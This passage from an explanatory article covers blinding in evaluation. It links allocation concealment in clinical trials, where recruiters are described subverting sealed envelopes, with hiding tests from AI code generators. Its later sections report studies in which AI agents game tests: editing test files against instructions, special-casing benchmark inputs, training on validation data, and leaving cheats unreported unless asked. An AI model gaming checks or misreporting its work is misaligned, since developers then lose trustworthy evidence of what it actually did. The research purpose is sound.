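Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier verdicts altogether, because correct notes can help. In their tests of safeguards on Sonnet, notes overturned 18% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. An instruction not to defer reduced these figures to 5% and 12%, so it also prevented many useful corrections. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from a new check that the note prompted. In one case, a judge found an archived copy of a blocked web page and discovered that the agent's claim about it was false.

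This is a good reason to let an evaluator read the note, but only after it has reached a verdict. If the orchestrator records the first verdict before revealing the note, the developer can see what changed and whether the evaluator found new evidence or merely deferred.

### Recording several verdicts separately

The same order matters when several evaluators grade one artifact. If the second evaluator reads the first one's verdict, their agreement may reflect one assessment instead of two. Each should therefore record a verdict and its reasons before seeing anyone else's. Even then, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because different models often make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

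effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges provide nine independent votes when r = 0 and one when r = 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model separately judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

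Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, worth about 3.5 independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

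Separate first verdicts cannot remove these shared errors, but they prevent the evaluators from adding to them by copying one another. They also let a developer estimate r on work whose correct grade is known. At Kohli's value of 0.39, an unlimited number of similar judges would count for no more than about 2.6 independent votes. A different kind of check, such as running the order download on sample customers, may therefore add more than another judge.

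## How treatment allocation leaks in trials, and which methods conceal it

A recruiter who knows the next assignment can steer healthier patients into one arm, and the trial's result can then be wrong even if a blinded assessor measures every patient correctly. Allocation concealment is meant to prevent this by hiding the next assignment from the recruiter.

A random list is not enough on its own. Suppose a surgeon is recruiting for a trial comparing a new operation with the standard one. The next four entries on the list are standard, new, new, standard, and four patients arrive, aged 45, 75, 50 and 80. If the surgeon enrols them in that order, the average age in each arm is 62.5.

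Now suppose the surgeon has seen the list and thinks the new operation is too risky for older people. They ask the 45-year-old to come back later and give the first place to the 75-year-old. The 45-year-old and the 50-year-old then take the two places for the new operation, and the 80-year-old takes the last place. The list hasn't changed and each arm still has two patients, but the average age is now 47.5 with the new operation and 77.5 with the standard one. The younger patients will probably recover better whichever operation they have.

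Recruiters do not need to change the order to bias a trial. A recruiter who knows the next assignment may change what they tell a patient about the trial, or how readily they approach a borderline case (Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson, 2016, *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*).

The resulting bias can favour either arm. A recruiter who wants the new treatment to succeed may save it for patients likely to do well, which exaggerates its benefit. A recruiter who wants to help the sickest patients may save it for them, which hides its benefit. Of 57 methodological publications that Paludan-Müller and colleagues reviewed, only 11 mentioned that the bias can occur in both directions.

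### A hernia trial that replaced its envelopes

Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues (2017), in *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial*, describe a trial from the mid-1990s that changed its allocation method partway through. It enrolled 654 hernia patients under 28 clinicians at 23 centres in the UK and Ireland. For the first 327 patients, each clinician held a set of numbered, sealed envelopes and was supposed to open the next one after enrolling a patient. For the other 327, the clinician telephoned the trial office with the patient's details, and a computer there produced the assignment.

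The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, so clinicians may have thought it less suitable for older, frailer patients. The table shows the median ages for the whole trial and for the three clinicians whose figures stood out.

| Patients | Envelopes: new operation / control | Telephone: new operation / control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59 / 63 (p < 0.01) | 59 / 57 (p = 0.37) |
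| Clinician 3 | 57 / 72 (p < 0.01) | 61 / 70 (four patients, not tested) |
| Clinician 4 | 33 / 69 (p < 0.001) | 63 / 65 (p = 0.99) |
| Clinician 5 | 47 / 72 (p = 0.03) | 57 / 62 (p = 0.91) |

These three clinicians enrolled 97 of the 327 patients in the envelope period. The other clinicians' patients showed no clear difference in age between the arms, so the four-year gap for the whole trial was much smaller than the gaps among these three clinicians' patients.

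Kennedy and colleagues plotted the order in which one surgeon's patients joined the trial against their envelope numbers. If the surgeon had followed the rules, patient 1 would have had envelope 1, patient 2 envelope 2, and so on, forming a straight line. Instead, the surgeon never used envelopes 3, 11 or 16, and patients 15 to 20 had envelopes 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23. A missing envelope suggests that somebody learned what was in it and chose another.

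The changes in envelope order probably mattered less than the missing envelopes. The order changed five times among the three clinicians' patients, and in only two of those cases did the skipped card show a different treatment from the card used. Even if the surgeon had used every envelope in order, that would not have ruled out tampering, because someone who opens envelopes early can book patients to match the treatments inside. The trialists left the three clinicians' results out of the final analysis.

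The trial clearly shows that the envelopes failed, but not how much of the later balance under the telephone system came from hiding the assignments. The new system also used *minimisation*, which assigns each patient to the arm that will best balance chosen characteristics. Age was one of them, so minimisation would have tended to even out the ages whether or not concealment had improved.

### How recruiters find out the next assignment

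People rarely admit to this kind of tampering. For *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, Schulz (1995) collected anonymous accounts from more than 20 workshops for junior doctors and medical school staff, each with 20 to 25 participants. At every workshop, more than half the participants described at least one case in which they or someone else had worked out upcoming assignments. The share of trials that recruiters had subverted could be smaller, since some participants had worked on more than ten.

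Most of the methods for discovering allocations were simple. Some trials posted the allocation list on a bulletin board, where recruiters checked it before enrolling anyone. Others used envelopes that a recruiter could hold up to a light bulb, compare by weight, or open one after another until the preferred treatment appeared. When the envelopes were opaque, a few people took them to the radiology department's "hot light", a bulb bright enough to shine through the paper. One doctor, unable to break the code on a set of drug containers, searched the lead investigator's office for the list, with help from a colleague who walked in and was impressed by the effort.

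Many of these people did not understand the damage they were doing. One wanted more practice at a particular type of hysterectomy. In a later survey that Paludan-Müller and colleagues review, recruiters often said they had wanted to give a patient the treatment they thought best, or to show that a treatment worked.

Some recruiters predict assignments without tampering with anything. In *Minimisation-reducing predictability for multicentre trials*, Brown, Thorpe and Hawkins (2005) studied how easily recruiters could do this and reported a survey of 25 clinicians and research nurses. Four (16%) said they kept a log of past assignments to predict the next one. According to slides from a 2006 meeting of EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, some of the other 21 had not realised that prediction was possible. The 16% is rough, because the sample was small, all the respondents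 worked with one trials unit, and they had reason to deny keeping a log.

### What each method requires one to trust

No experiment has compared all the methods of concealing an allocation list. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based roughly on how much each depends on the good behaviour of people who might gain from knowing the next assignment.

| Method | What one has to trust | A way it fails |
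|---|---|---|
| Open list | Recruiters will ignore what they can read | They check the list before enrolling |
| Alternation, or assignment by birth date | Recruiters will ignore a rule they know | The last patient, or the next one's birthday, reveals the assignment |
| Sealed envelopes | Every recruiter will open them in order, and only after enrolment | Early opening, bright lights, skipped numbers |
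| Coded drug containers | The contents, labels and weights are indistinguishable | Tablets or labels differ slightly |
| Pharmacy control | Pharmacists understand the list and follow it | They depart from it for convenience |
| Central allocation by telephone or computer | The office or software registers the patient first and releases one assignment at a time | A caller obtains several assignments at once |

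The order in the middle is debatable. Coded containers work very well in a double-blind drug trial, where recruiters also do not learn which treatment past patients received, but they are no use in a trial of surgery. Pharmacists have less reason than recruiters to favour particular patients, but they can still make mistakes. Schulz describes a pharmacy managing randomisation that ran out of one of the two drugs over a weekend and gave everyone the other so that enrolment would not slow down.

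To make envelopes more secure, Schulz recommends lining them with foil or cardboard and writing the patient's name on the outside before opening them. Carbon paper inside copies the name onto the assignment card, which records who was meant to receive that assignment. Foil stops people from reading a card through the paper, but anyone with access to the envelope can still open it early. In *Oral nutritional supplements for older hip fracture patients at nutritional risk* (2026), an open feasibility trial, a person with no clinical role wrapped the cards for 130 envelopes in foil, but the research staff had access to the locked room that held the envelopes.

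Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson (2016), in *Allocation concealment in randomised controlled trials*, examined 79 trials that four leading medical journals published in mid-2015. They judged concealment inadequate in 15 (19%) because the trials used envelopes, small blocks at each site, or both. An earlier review of the same journals had found 18% in 2002, so practice had not improved.

Central allocation also lets a trial delay the assignment until the recruiter can no longer act on it. In their SPIRIT 2025 guidance, Hróbjartsson and colleagues quote a surgical protocol in which the anaesthetist reveals the assignment only once the patient is unconscious and ready for the operation. They also advise keeping the people who create the list completely separate from those who enrol patients. Otherwise, a recruiter who made the list could consult a copy.

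### Predicting the list without seeing it

Upcoming assignments don't stay secret if past ones reveal them. Trialists usually want arms of similar size throughout a trial, so they often build the assignment list from *blocks*. A block of four has two places for arm A and two for arm B, in one of six equally likely orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA or BAAB. In an open trial, the recruiter sees each patient's assignment after they join and can keep a tally.

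Blackwell and Hodges (1957), in *Design for the Control of Selection Bias*, introduced the standard model of a recruiter who guesses in this way. The best strategy, as Diaconis and Graham (1981) explain, is to guess the most probable assignment each time. In a block, that is whichever arm has more places left. The chances of a correct guess in a block of four are:

1. **First patient: 1/2.** Both arms have two places left.
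2. **Second patient: 2/3.** If the first patient went to A, one A and two Bs remain, so the recruiter guesses B.
3. **Third patient: 2/3.** Two times in three, the first two patients went to different arms, one place remains in each, and the guess is a coin toss. One time in three, they went to the same arm and the answer is certain. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.
4. **Fourth patient: 1.** Only one place remains.

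Adding these gives the expected number of correct guesses:

1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 17/6 ≈ 2.83

A recruiter who keeps a tally guesses 71% of a four-patient block correctly on average, compared with 50% without a tally. Hewitt and Torgerson (2006), in *Is restricted randomisation necessary?*, also give 71%, but attribute it to a recruiter who always guesses the opposite of the previous assignment. That rule has a 1/2 chance of being right for the first patient and a 2/3 chance for each of the others, so it averages 2.5 correct guesses out of 4, or 62.5%.

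For a block of 2n patients, the best strategy gets n + ½(4ⁿ / C − 1) correct on average, where C is the number of possible orders. Larger blocks reduce the recruiter's advantage, but slowly:

| Block size | Expected correct guesses | Share correct | Share the recruiter can know for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 71% | 33% |
| 6 | 4.10 | 68% | 25% |
| 8 | 5.33 | 67% | 20% |
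| 20 | 12.34 | 62% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the recruiter knows the block size. Trialists often keep the size secret or vary it at random, which removes most of the recruiter's certainty about the next allocation but does not reduce their average advantage in guessing it. Both arms have equal numbers of patients at the start of every block, so the arm with more places left is always the one with fewer patients so far. A recruiter can therefore follow the best guessing strategy without knowing the block size.

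Mixing in blocks of two makes prediction easier, as Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson point out. (Their figure of 88% for guessing the opposite in a mix of twos and fours is too high, though. The rule is right 75% of the time in blocks of two and 62.5% in blocks of four, so a mixture must fall in between.)

Predictable blocks can defeat even central allocation. Clark and colleagues describe a trial of rehabilitation after hip fracture, published by Turner and colleagues in 2006, that used telephone randomisation. Partway through, someone worked out that the block size was six. Recruiters could then predict some assignments, and the resulting selection bias ruined the trial. Kennedy and colleagues are more cautious, and say only that predictable blocks were the probable cause.

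Clark and colleagues also cite a trial of extra oxygen for premature babies with an eye disease. At some hospitals, recruitment fell after a baby was assigned to the oxygen arm. The clinicians expected the next baby to go to the control arm and held back those they thought needed oxygen.

*Simple randomisation* is the surest way to stop people predicting the next allocation from a tally of earlier ones, because it assigns each patient independently, as if by a coin toss. The arms may end up unequal in size or differ by chance in characteristics such as age. Hewitt and Torgerson argue that in trials with more than about 100 patients, analysts can adjust for such differences afterwards with little loss of precision. Only 21 of the 232 trials they reviewed from 2002 had used simple randomisation.

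Trialists who want closer balance between treatment groups can use large blocks and share a randomization list across hospitals. A recruiter at a hospital with its own list sees every assignment in the block, but when the list is shared, many assignments happen elsewhere, so the local tally is a poorer guide to the next one.

Minimisation is another option, especially with some randomness added. Brown's team recommended assigning the patient to the arm that improves the balance only 80% of the time. But more complicated methods create more opportunities for error. Hewitt and Torgerson mention an obstetric trial that had to start again because a fault in its minimisation software produced large imbalances in age and ethnicity, the characteristics it was supposed to balance.

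### Baseline imbalance as a sign of tampering

Kennedy and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the patients' ages at *baseline*, before treatment. Statisticians usually discourage significance tests on baseline characteristics, because any difference in a properly randomised trial is due to chance. That reasoning holds only if randomisation worked, which is what an investigator who suspects tampering wants to check. However, these tests detect tampering only if it is substantial and affects a recorded characteristic.

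Counting the participants in each arm can sometimes reveal misallocation. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson noticed that a trial with three centres and blocks of two had 464 participants in one arm and 452 in the other, when the difference should have been at most three. The trialists confirmed that they had misallocated ten people, all to the intervention arm.

For trials that use blocks, Clark and colleagues recommend the Berger-Exner test, which checks whether patients' baseline characteristics are related to their position in the block. Allocations later in a block are easier to predict, so if the patients in those positions differ systematically, somebody may have chosen them.

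Tampering too slight to detect in one trial may still be detectable across many. Clark, Burke and colleagues compared the ages of the two arms in open trials from four leading journals (*A review found small variable blocking schemes may not protect against selection bias*, 2022). The true age difference between randomly assigned arms is zero, so the differences observed in the trials should vary only by chance. I² estimates the percentage of variation that chance does not explain.

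| Randomisation method | Trials | I² for age | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of four only | 14 | 62% | 0.001 |
| Varying blocks, some of two | 13 | 40% | 0.07 |
| Other blocks, all larger than two | 27 | 0% | 0.65 |
| Simple randomisation | 8 | 0% | 0.44 |
| Minimisation | 18 | 0% | 0.98 |

The most predictable lists have the most unexplained variation, which is consistent with recruiters predicting allocations. No group of trials had a clear average difference in age between arms, as would be expected if some recruiters steered older patients into the treatment arm and others steered them away. But most of the groups are small, and only the result for blocks of four is clearly beyond chance. Excluding patients after randomisation could also unbalance the ages. We can infer little about tampering from the zero for minimisation, because trials often minimise on age, and the age differences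 between arms in this group varied even less than expected by chance.

Recruiters may select patients on something other than age. Clark's (2022) doctoral thesis, also titled *Allocation concealment in randomised controlled trials*, describes a review of back pain treatments in which I² was 22% for age but 56% for patients' initial pain scores. Investigators looking for tampering should therefore check the characteristic that recruiters would be most tempted to select on.

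A baseline imbalance does not measure how wrong a trial's result is. Page and colleagues pooled two studies comparing trials with and without baseline imbalance and found a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) of 1.03 (0.89 to 1.19), so imbalanced trials did not show larger benefits on average.

### How much poor concealment changes the results

In a 1995 study of 250 trials, Schulz and colleagues found that inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41%, equivalent to a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) of 0.59. Later estimates of the exaggeration are much smaller. Page and colleagues pooled seven studies and got an ROR of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) for trials whose concealment was inadequate or unclear.

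The average bias was larger for subjective outcomes, at 0.80 (0.71 to 0.90), while deaths (1.02) and other objective outcomes (1.03) showed almost no bias. This pattern is strange for selection bias, because if recruiters steer younger patients into one arm, that arm should have fewer deaths as well as better pain scores. Poor blinding would mainly affect subjective outcomes, and trials with poor concealment also tend to have poor blinding, so some of the apparent effect of concealment may be due to blinding. BRANDO, the largest study in the pool, adjusted for double blinding and still found 0.82 (0.70 to 0.94) for subjective outcomes, but "double blind" is too vague a label for the adjustment to have removed all of blinding's effect.

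Results for particular fields are mixed. Armijo-Olivo, Saltaji and colleagues (2015), in *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, studied physical therapy trials and estimated that poor concealment exaggerated benefits by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero (−0.06 to 0.30). The estimate converts to an ROR of about 0.80, which is a larger bias than Page's average, but the study was too imprecise to detect a bias of that size. Combining it with an earlier study of osteoarthritis gave 0.14 (0.02 to 0.26). Neither figure independently supports Page and colleagues' findings, because their analysis of subjective outcomes had included both studies.

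By contrast, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* (2022) found no bias on average across 46 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes. The ratio was 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04), which rules out the 10% exaggeration in Page's pool, at least for nutrition. A broader review, *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* (2022), found a significant link between poor concealment and larger effects in 11 of 18 analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only 1 of 6 analyses of outcomes on a scale.

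All of these studies depend on what trial reports disclose. Of the 393 physical therapy trials, 282 did not clearly describe their allocation concealment, and the researchers had to group them with trials that had not concealed allocation. Some of the 282 had probably used a sound method without reporting it, which would make the bias look smaller than it is. Biases in opposite directions would also partly cancel out in the average. If that were common, however, results should vary noticeably more among poorly concealed trials than among well-concealed ones, and BRANDO found only slightly more variation.

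## Hiding tests from the generator, and how feedback reveals them

Hiding tests from the generator is like allocation concealment in a clinical trial, but the tests are harder to keep secret because a generator usually revises its work after each grade. Each grade reveals a little about the tests, much as past treatment assignments help a recruiter predict the next one.

### What the generator needs to know

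Suppose the coding agent in the order-download example can read the sample customers. Customer 14 returned one of two items, and the test passes only if that customer's row is marked "partly refunded". The agent could pass by writing a rule that handles every partial refund. It could also pass by *special-casing*, which here means writing a line that prints "partly refunded" whenever the customer number is 14.

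The generator needs the specification, which should state that partial refunds must be marked, but not the *test instances*, meaning the particular customers and the expected output for each. In Anthropic's application-building system, the generator and the evaluator agree on grading criteria beforehand. They can do this without revealing test instances to the generator as long as the criteria describe only requirements.

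Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied what generators do when they know which cases count towards their score. Three frontier models rewrote small programs for graphics chips to make them faster. After each attempt, a model received timings for a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and the search kept any version that improved the score. Gallego then timed the final program once on a hidden configuration. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 showed no such gain on the hidden one. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware, but the other 14 suited the measured configurations in ways that did not generalise.

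No prompt asked the models to game the test. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate fast path for when a parameter was 2, a value it called "the benchmark case". The program ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 10% slower than the original on the hidden one.

Three of the task specifications mentioned the hidden configuration by mistake. Four of the winning programs contained code written specially for it, and all four passed the hidden test. When Gallego removed the mention and repeated the search, the special code disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's first program ran at 2.3 times the original's speed on the hidden configuration, while the program it wrote without the mention ran at 0.68 times. The overall pass rate hardly changed, however, so the leak affected only some tasks. A developer who hides a test file should also search the specification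 for details copied from it.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a test might require 5 where the specification implies 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second that requires a different answer. Agents are told to follow the specification, so any agent that passes has cheated.

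The agents could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which involve a single function. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others special-cased the inputs, counted a test's calls to the function so they could change the answer on the second call, or created a value that compared as equal to any text.

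Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding them cut successful cheating to nearly zero, which is almost inevitable because an agent can hardly fit a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding tests therefore removes the opportunity to cheat, but this result doesn't show that it makes a model less inclined to cheat.

Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped the agents from tampering with the files, but the agents could still write code that special-cased the tests. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only.

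The loss of honest performance has at least two possible explanations. A generator that can't run the tests loses a way to find its mistakes, which developers can address by giving it a separate set of practice tests. The tests may also contain requirements that the written task omits, in which case the task needs a better specification.

### Truthgate and notices of review

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench tasks from *ImpossibleBench* on three newer models. The agents could again read and edit the tests, and they had three submissions with feedback.

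| Model | Impossible tasks | Passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 180 | 39 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 180 | 5 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 120 | 2 (1.7%) |

Half of each model's tasks were conflicting ones, and no model passed any of these, so all of Sonnet's cheating was on the one-off tasks, where it cheated on 43%. Every cheat used special-casing. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model strength, since Sonnet is between the other two models in strength.

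Ghosh examined when the cheating began, using these 46 cheats and nine more from runs described below. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. In the others, it had seen at least one test run fail, but agents that cheated had not failed more times in a row than those that did not cheat. This exploratory analysis suggests that an agent can cheat without first getting stuck, and that reading the test can be enough to prompt cheating.

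Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated the same 60 one-off tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

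All four reductions are much larger than chance would explain. The effect of the "recorded" notice appeared again in a later experiment, where Sonnet cheated on 6 of 60 tasks with the notice and 24 without it. On 30 solvable tasks, Sonnet passed 28 or 29, depending on the notice, and 29 without one. This rules out a large loss of honest performance, but not a small one.

A model told that its work will be reviewed might hide its cheating instead of stopping. To test this, Ghosh told Sonnet that the session was recorded but gave it a private workspace that was supposedly unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used the private workspace to write a cheat. The experiment could reliably have detected a return to the original rate of cheating, but had less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise half as large.

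The cheats that remained under the AI-reviewer notice may have been harder to spot. Ghosh classified 8 of the 9 by Sonnet and Haiku as stealthy, compared with 15 of 41 without the notice, but urges caution about this result. An LLM judge caught all 55 cheats, including these nine. The agents also disclosed every cheat when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. Asking the generator what it did and what the user should know is therefore an easy way to supplement a hidden test, at least for these models.

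Telling the generator that somebody will check its work does not reveal which cases they will try, so the generator cannot fit its work to those cases as it could if it saw the tests. The most effective sentence stated a rule that a developer could include in any specification, and did not mention a reviewer. Ghosh's data cannot show whether the other notices worked by making detection seem likely or by reminding the model of a similar rule.

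Instructions had a large effect on cheating in *ImpossibleBench* too. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to abandon the task and call for a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

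However, a narrowly worded rule can fail. One of Gallego's specifications forbade programs from fixing certain parameters in advance. The winning program complied with this rule by reading the parameter when it ran, but then checked whether it had the value used in the benchmark and, if so, switched to a special fast path. The broader rule "Do not special-case tests" covers that trick.

Ghosh's experiments covered one company's models and short, single-function tasks, and the notices were tried almost entirely on Sonnet. The agents could read the tests throughout, so the results do not show how a notice compares with hiding the tests. A developer can use both, since a notice takes only one sentence and some cheating continued under every notice.

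### When a hidden test is wrong

Mistakes in a test do more harm when the test is hidden. Suppose the specification says refunds must be "clearly marked", and a hidden test checks for the exact word "Refunded". An agent that writes "Money returned" has arguably met the specification but fails the test. It would have used the expected word if it could have read the test.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes such faults in coding tasks built automatically from real software projects. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the instructions, and others required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The process that built the tasks had checked that each test failed on the old code and passed on the accepted fix, but a test can pass this check and still reject a different correct solution.

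The Qwen team built an LLM judge to find faulty tasks and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The judge had an F1 of 91% to 95% when deciding whether instructions were clear, but 75% to 81% when deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. It judged this match best when it could see the accepted solution.

Faulty tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved in repeated attempts. If every generator fails a hidden test, a developer should therefore check the test for faults before concluding that it is difficult. After the team removed tasks that the judge considered faulty, training on the remaining tasks improved a model's results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

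Even a good hidden test may not show how the generator got its answer. The Qwen team reviewed the records of a model's attempts at its training tasks and found that it had overfitted to visible tests in 30% of the attempts. Of those attempts, 52% solved the task, compared with 60% of all attempts. The model may have overfitted more often on harder tasks, so the difference does not prove that overfitting caused the failures. In another 4% of attempts, the model had looked for the published solution, which hiding the tests does not prevent, and 72% of those attempts passed.

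### How a score reveals the answers

A generator can overfit to tests it never sees, because each score carries some information about them. As an artificial example, suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a generator with no skill submits 100 sets of random answers and receives only the total score for each. The generator reverses every answer in any set that scores below half, then combines the 100 sets by majority vote on each item.

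The combined answers will score about 60%:

1. **Score each random set.** A set gets 500 items right on average. The typical distance from 500, in either direction, is √(1,000 / 2π), or about 12.6 items.
2. **Reverse the sets that score below half.** Every set now scores at least 500, and the average is about 512.6. Each answer therefore has a 51.26% chance of being right.
3. **Take the majority vote.** On any one item, about 51.26 of the 100 votes will be right, with a standard deviation of 5. The average is 0.25 standard deviations above the 50 votes needed for a tie, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

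On 1,000 new items, the same method would score 50%, because nothing has been learned about them.

The same steps work for *k* submissions and *n* items. Each vote has an advantage of 1/√(2πn) over a coin toss, so *k* votes put the average k/√(2πn) votes above a tie. The standard deviation is √k/2. Dividing one by the other gives √(2k/πn) standard deviations, and when this is small:

expected score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

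With 100 submissions and 1,000 items, this gives 1/2 + 0.318 × 0.316, or about 60%. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it, while quadrupling the items halves it.

| Random submissions | Score on the 1,000 reused items | Score on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |

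(The last two scores are slightly lower than the formula gives, because it is accurate only for small advantages.)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that the inflation can grow at this rate. Their version discards the sets that score below half instead of reversing them, which in the example leaves about 50 sets and gives a final score of about 57%. They also showed that rounding the scores stops the leak only if the rounding step is around 1/√n or larger. With 1,000 items, that is about 3 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages would not be enough.

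### Overfitting without trying to cheat

Ordinary work done in good faith can have the same effect as submitting random answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who wanted to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 measurements. All the measurements were random noise, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst had 10,000 records to learn from and another 10,000 held back as a test.

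The analyst kept measurements that seemed related to the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked strongest. This predictor scored over 63% on the held-back records and 50% on new ones, because checking each measurement against the held-back data had selected measurements that happened to fit that data. Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*, because each choice adapts to earlier results from the same test. A coding agent that keeps every change that raises its hidden-test score could overfit to the hidden tests in the same way.

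Repeated feedback leads to overfitting to a hidden test less often than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on part of a hidden test. Their final ranking depends on another part that is used only once. The paper compared the rankings on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

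In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts on each. The agents saw their scores on a *validation set*, examples held back for comparing models, but not the examples themselves. Performance on a separate set that the agents never used rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting.

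The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 checks, agents scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on the unused set. Many had trained their models on the validation examples. Access to the examples was not the only change, because the instructions also differed between the two conditions and some tasks had smaller validation sets or deliberately mislabelled data.

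These results look much better than Gallego's partly because the tests were larger. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while Gallego's models typically received feedback on about three configurations. Gallego's models could also tell which configuration was running and write code specifically for it.

The yes-or-no example is also unusually easy to exploit because a random answer is right half the time, so even a guess produces an informative score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) proves that the worst possible score inflation is smaller when each item has many possible answers. A random spreadsheet will almost never match the expected one, so a coding agent would learn little from random attempts. This protection disappears if the feedback includes the expected output.

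### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* to let people submit repeatedly without learning much from small changes in the score. The developer chooses a step size, such as 3 percentage points. For each submission, the program that runs the hidden test does the following:

1. It calculates the error rate on the hidden items.
2. It compares this with the best error rate reported so far.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than the step, it reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
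4. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

In the example with random answers, suppose the best reported score is 51%. With a step of 3 points, a new set of answers must score above 54% to change the reply, and only about one random set in 200 will. A set that scored 49% gets the same reply as one that scored 51%, so the generator can't use the reply to choose which to reverse.

The guarantee holds for any strategy, including deliberate attacks. With a suitable step, the reported best is very likely to be within a margin of the true best that grows in proportion to:

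(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The proof works by counting the sequences of replies the Ladder can produce. There are relatively few, because an error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a full step only a limited number of times. A fixed strategy can therefore lead to relatively few different submissions, and a large enough test will score all of them accurately. The margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions, which grows far more slowly than the square root of that number.

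A step that suits the start of a project may be too large later on. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much the new submission and the previous best differ across individual items. They describe its statistical test as mainly heuristic, but in their experiments this version resisted an attack with random answers on 4,000 items. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary scores.

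Bertran and colleagues went further and told their agents only whether each submission had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, agents that received this yes-or-no reply did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Exact scores may matter more on tasks where progress comes in small steps.

The published formulas show what each approach can guarantee. The table assumes 100 submissions, 1,000 hidden items and 95% confidence.

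| What the generator learns | Guaranteed margin of error |
|---|---|
| Nothing until it has written all 100 submissions | 6 points |
| Whether each submission is a new best, stopping after seven improvements | 12 points |
| The Ladder's reported score, with the best choice of step | 33 points |

A margin of 33 points is useless in practice. The Ladder did far better in the experiments than these worst-case limits, but a developer with 1,000 items cannot rely on its proof, and most coding tasks have far fewer tests than that.

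### The reusable holdout

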